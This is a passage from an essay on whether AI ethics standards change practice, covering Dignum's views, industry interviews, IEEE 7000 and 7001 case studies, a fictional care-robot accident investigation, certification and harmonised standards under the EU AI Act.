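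Severe risks are also a problem for the fourth step of her 2022 argument. Liability makes a company pay, after an incident, for harm it should have prevented. That may be enough to make the seller of a hiring tool follow a bias standard, but it would do little about a catastrophe that left no courts, or a disaster whose damages far exceeded what the company owned. For risks of that size, lawmakers would have to require tests before release.

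Dignum could accept much of this, since she called the further development of technical tools crucial. She would still disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and which problems deserve attention first. Alignment research also will not fix the staffing problem at the welfare office. Her point about institutions applies to the severe risks too. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, someone needs the authority to stop its release, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to overrule its own testers.

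## Evidence on whether ethics standards change practice

People who are asked about ethics early in a project think of more values and more possible harms. There is far less evidence that they then build better products, and much of that evidence comes from people who helped write the standards.

### The 2019 industry study

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies about how they dealt with ethics when developing AI (*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, 2019). Two of the companies had fewer than 25 employees, and the largest, a consultancy, had more than 100,000. The companies' work included healthcare software and vehicles.

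The researchers, from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, drew on Dignum's 2017 paper for three of their concepts: accountability, responsibility and transparency. They used her definition of accountability, which is explaining and justifying one's decisions to the people concerned. They treated responsibility as an inner sense of obligation and added predictability as part of transparency.

Because people understand the word "ethics" differently, the interviewers mostly asked practical questions, such as whether the company could trace a design decision to the person who made it. They looked for concerns that had led to action. In their comparison, someone who worries about their weight but doesn't change their diet or exercise isn't committed to losing it.

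All six respondents thought ethics was useful to their organisation, but all six said their AI development did not take ethics into account. None of the companies used a tool or method designed for AI ethics.

The companies did some ethics work under other names. Three kept documentation of who had decided what, and two of those also carried out audits. The healthcare developer's team removed functions from its system to make it more predictable. The companies did worse on responsibility. Respondents thought mainly of physical harm, and they expected users to judge the system's suggestions critically, even though they believed users would gain little from seeing the technical details.

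The researchers concluded that regulation makes developers deal with ethical issues and raises their awareness of them. The healthcare developer's answers support only the first claim. Strict rules meant that such matters "come as a given", so the team thought about ethics even less. A good standard might likewise change what developers do without making them more reflective.

Six interviews in Finland cannot represent the industry, and the researchers acknowledged that American companies might be more aware of the debate. The First Edition of EAD came out the same year as the study, and IEEE had not yet published any of the P7000 standards. The study is therefore evidence that a set of principles had not reached these developers, not that standards fail. The researchers attributed this to a lack of practical tools, which the standards were supposed to supply.

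Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, still described a "huge gap" between guidelines and their implementation. They surveyed the literature rather than repeating the interviews, so their paper cannot show whether practice improved after the standards appeared.

### Making transparency measurable

IEEE 7001 is a test of whether a committee can turn a principle into something an assessor can check. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explained the draft standard a few months before its approval. Andreas Theodorou, Dignum's colleague at Umeå, was one of the paper's thirteen authors.

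The working group defined transparency as giving someone honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that person can understand. What counts as transparent therefore depends on the audience. The standard covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 to 5, and an assessor checks whether the system has the feature that a level requires.

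In simplified form, the draft's levels for robots were as follows for two of the groups:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
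| 3 | The robot can answer "Why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "What would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also receive tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but a designer can give users the visualisation without the manual. Level 1 reflects what well-designed systems already did in 2021, and the higher levels were meant to challenge designers to do more.

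A system complies if it reaches level 1 for only one group. A company could therefore supply a manual, give investigators nothing and still call its robot compliant. Winfield and colleagues recognised that a bare claim of compliance would mislead, and they wanted assessors to report the levels for every group. They also suggested using an ethical risk assessment to choose the levels. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, level 3 is enough for accident investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

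### A care robot that fails to call for help

In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues worked through a fictional accident that shows what such a log is for. Rose, an elderly woman, lives with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and is supposed to call for help if she falls. She climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and slips. A neighbour finds her on the floor some time later, while the robot wanders around the flat.

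The investigators learn from the robot's log that it had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub linking the devices in Rose's home. Its camera and navigation sensors were producing faulty data, and it had not registered her fall. It had noticed the lost connection and asked for help aloud, but Rose probably did not understand the problem.

A level 2 log would show the lost connection and the bad sensor data. At level 3, investigators could also see that the robot had decided to tell Rose about the fault, and at level 4 they could find out why it told her and not an engineer.

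The investigators could not have explained the damaged sensors from any log. They learned from the cleaner that the retirement complex required her to wipe the whole robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have worked because its signal went through the same hub. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed at one of its main functions. They recommend a backup connection over the mobile network and fault alerts sent to a maintenance engineer.

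The example also shows a limit of the standard. Rose's robot could have reached level 5 for investigators and still left her on the floor. Transparency helps people prevent further accidents if someone investigates and the manufacturer acts on the findings.

In February 2024 the Bristol Robotics Laboratory staged an accident with a real exoskeleton, a powered suit that helps its wearer lift things. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers acted out a scuffle between two warehouse workers, followed by a fall. Two other volunteers, who did not know the script, then investigated.

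The investigators concluded with high confidence that the fall happened because the suit had lost power, since every value in the log had dropped to zero. They could not determine whether its wearer had pushed his colleague in the scuffle. The log showed no arm movements at that moment, but a fault that day had stopped it from recording the muscle sensors. An assessor who had checked beforehand only that the suit had a logger would have missed the fault.

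Level 3 for investigators also depended on a standard log format, which did not yet exist for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) provides a draft format that specifies how to date, label and store each record. The fields for the robot's decisions and reasons are optional, so a manufacturer could follow the format without logging any decisions, although IEEE 7001 separately requires manufacturers to log them from level 3.

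The users' levels include explaining a robot's last action, which was beyond the state of the art in 2021. A language model can now answer almost any "why" question fluently, but the answer may not describe what caused the behaviour. The standard's definition requires honesty about causes, which is much harder to test than whether the robot replies. Winfield and colleagues also warned that explanations can make people too confident in a system.

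IEEE 7001 makes the principle of transparency checkable. An assessor can most easily check whether information is available, but available information is only part of what people need to understand the system.

### Case studies of IEEE 7000

Most of the published evidence on IEEE 7000 comes from its own developers. Spiekermann and Winkler, who both belonged to the working group, summarised several case studies in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022). Value-based Engineering is their name for the method behind the standard.

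*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) lists four case studies that its authors ran to test their own method. In one, students analysed the platform of a Viennese telemedicine start-up and found 54 ways it could harm values and 63 values it could promote. But the company had already fixed its business purpose, and its managers were reluctant to change it.

Another case involved Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people. Its chief technology officer told Spiekermann, one of the method's inventors, that the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. This is one user's estimate of how much the design process would change, and it does not show whether the young people would be better off.

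Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) made a more systematic comparison in *The Power of Ethics*. Participants planned a food-delivery app, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine system, using both ordinary product planning and questions from the three ethical theories in IEEE 7000. The ethics questions produced more than three times as many ideas about values as ordinary planning did, and the ideas were more original and covered a wider range.

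The result is useful but not very surprising, since people asked about values tend to mention them. According to Bednar's dissertation, which covers the same products, the participants were students who drew up a technology roadmap before the ethical analysis, so they had already had time to think about each product. Nobody built the products, and a company under pressure to launch might discard most of the ideas.

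Winkler (2023) wrote in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* that a proper test of such frameworks would have teams develop the same software in parallel, each with a different method. He said nobody had ever done this, because it is expensive and the teams would differ in skill and motivation.

In an experiment, Winkler asked 293 people, most of them students, what developers of a navigation app should never forget. Depending on their group, they answered in terms of goals, needs, user requirements or values, with values defined either as in IEEE 7000 or in another way. Winkler and a second coder turned the answers into 89 system requirements, and another 162 people rated their likely effects on individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the technology itself.

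The IEEE 7000 definition brought no measurable ethical advantage, and Winkler called the results inconclusive. The experiment was not a fair test of the whole standard, because participants spent about five minutes on the task and had no ethical theories to guide them. But it suggests that a company will gain little by simply relabelling its goals as "values".

Companies outside the working group have also used the standard. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder of the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut describes workshops for an education provider that was getting a new administrative system with an AI assistant. She says the workshops uncovered risks early and built trust with the staff's works council. She gives no figures, and her firm uses the method in its consulting work.

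*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applies the method to a career-counselling chatbot. It looks for values that the chatbot undermined in its conversations and traces the problems to features of the system. This approach is promising for generative AI because developers can study real conversations instead of having to imagine every problem in advance. However, the paper does not show that a chatbot redesigned in this way gives better advice.

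Independent researchers could get much closer to an answer without the full parallel trial. They could choose several similar projects, randomly assign half of them to use the standard, and have outsiders who do not know which half that was count the complaints and failures a year after release.

### Free copies, certificates and users

IEEE offers IEEE 7001 at no charge through the GET programme, which removes one obstacle to use. The standard is also listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, where companies and officials can find it. The listing shows that the OECD considers the standard relevant, but not that anyone has built a system to meet it.

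*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment in which researchers followed IEEE 7001 when designing a more transparent robot, which gave people more information, supported by gestures and signs. The standard is therefore specific enough for people to work from, at least in a laboratory.

Claims of influence on industry are harder to assess. WU Vienna, where Spiekermann works, reports in *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* that BMW and UNICEF have "successfully tested" IEEE 7000, but it does not define success. It also reports training more than 250 students in the method since 2021, which may matter more in the long run if they use it in their jobs.

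Certification could provide better evidence, because an assessor has to look at a particular system. IEEE's programme, now called CertifAIEd, began as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. *AI Certification* (2021) examined it while IEEE was still developing it. IEEE planned a voluntary quality mark for transparency, accountability and bias, which another organisation would award. It had not yet decided whether an auditor would verify the applications.

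The mark's value depends largely on that decision. If a developer can fill in a checklist and nobody inspects the system, a buyer learns little more from the mark than from an advertisement. *AI Certification* recommends separate marks for the three subjects, so that a single label could not obscure a bias problem in a well-documented system. To judge the programme's effect, one would need to know how many systems it has assessed, how many failed and what their developers then changed.

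### The objections and the replies

The simplest reason to doubt that ethics standards change practice is that they are voluntary. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) still classifies the IEEE 7000 series as voluntary and rates its coverage of deployment and monitoring as partial. Careless companies can ignore the series, and the companies that adopt it may already have been careful.

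The 2019 interviews give some support to Dignum's reply that companies follow standards to limit their liability. The developers treated responsibility mostly as a matter of money, customers and law, so a standard is more likely to reach them if a hospital writes it into a contract or a regulator asks for it. But Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) observed in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that many standards are never used by any regulator.

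Critics also worry about who writes the standards. A large company can pay an employee to attend meetings for years, while a patients' group may have nobody to send. IEEE responds that anyone can join, but that doesn't help people who don't have the time.

In the cases described here, academics are more prominent than people from industry. Spiekermann wrote the first draft of IEEE 7000. The paper explaining IEEE 7001 has thirteen authors, of whom nine worked at universities, eight were based in Britain, and none gave an affiliation in Africa or Latin America. They may not be typical of the whole working group, but the list suggests that a standard can have a narrow set of authors without a corporate takeover. Paying for people from affected groups to take part would help with both narrow authorship and corporate takeover.

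A more fundamental objection is that engineers have no mandate to settle questions of value. The IEEE 7000 group replies that it settled only the procedure. Each organisation's executives rank the values together with stakeholder representatives, and one criterion is whether the leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking under their personal maxims. This avoids imposing one committee's morality on everybody, but it gives a great deal of power to company leaders, whom the public did not choose either.

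IEEE 7001 is a technical standard, but it still involves value judgements. A bystander's right to know that they are dealing with a machine is a moral claim, even if most people would agree with it. The best response is for standards writers to work within aims set by an elected legislature. For example, lawmakers would decide which kinds of discrimination are illegal, and standards writers would then decide how to test a system for bias.

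### Standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act follows roughly this model. Lawmakers set requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, on matters including data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the detailed standards at the European Commission's request. IEEE is not eligible to receive such a request.

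Once the Commission publishes a reference to one of these harmonised standards in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following IEEE 7000 does not create this presumption of conformity. A company may still choose not to use a harmonised standard, but it would then have to show for itself that its system complies.

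CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for the AI Act's harmonised standards. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. At the end of that year, no AI Act standard had appeared in the Official Journal, though this may have changed during 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards were not ready. Under the proposal, the rules for uses such as hiring could start as late as December 2027. The late standards thus gave the Commission a reason to delay legal protection, whereas companies only had to wait for advice when IEEE's bias standard was slow to appear.

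The legitimacy objection also matters more when standards have legal force. For instance, lawmakers require an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a committee that decides how to measure it will influence which systems people encounter. The EU funds some organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in standards work, but national standards bodies hold the votes. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. Someone rejected by a hiring system may need to read the standard before challenging the decision.

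The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. Until harmonised standards exist, developers can rely on a code of practice published in July 2025. Using a code in the meantime makes sense because the science of testing these models is young and the models change faster than committees can approve standards, though the code can only require tests that researchers have already developed.
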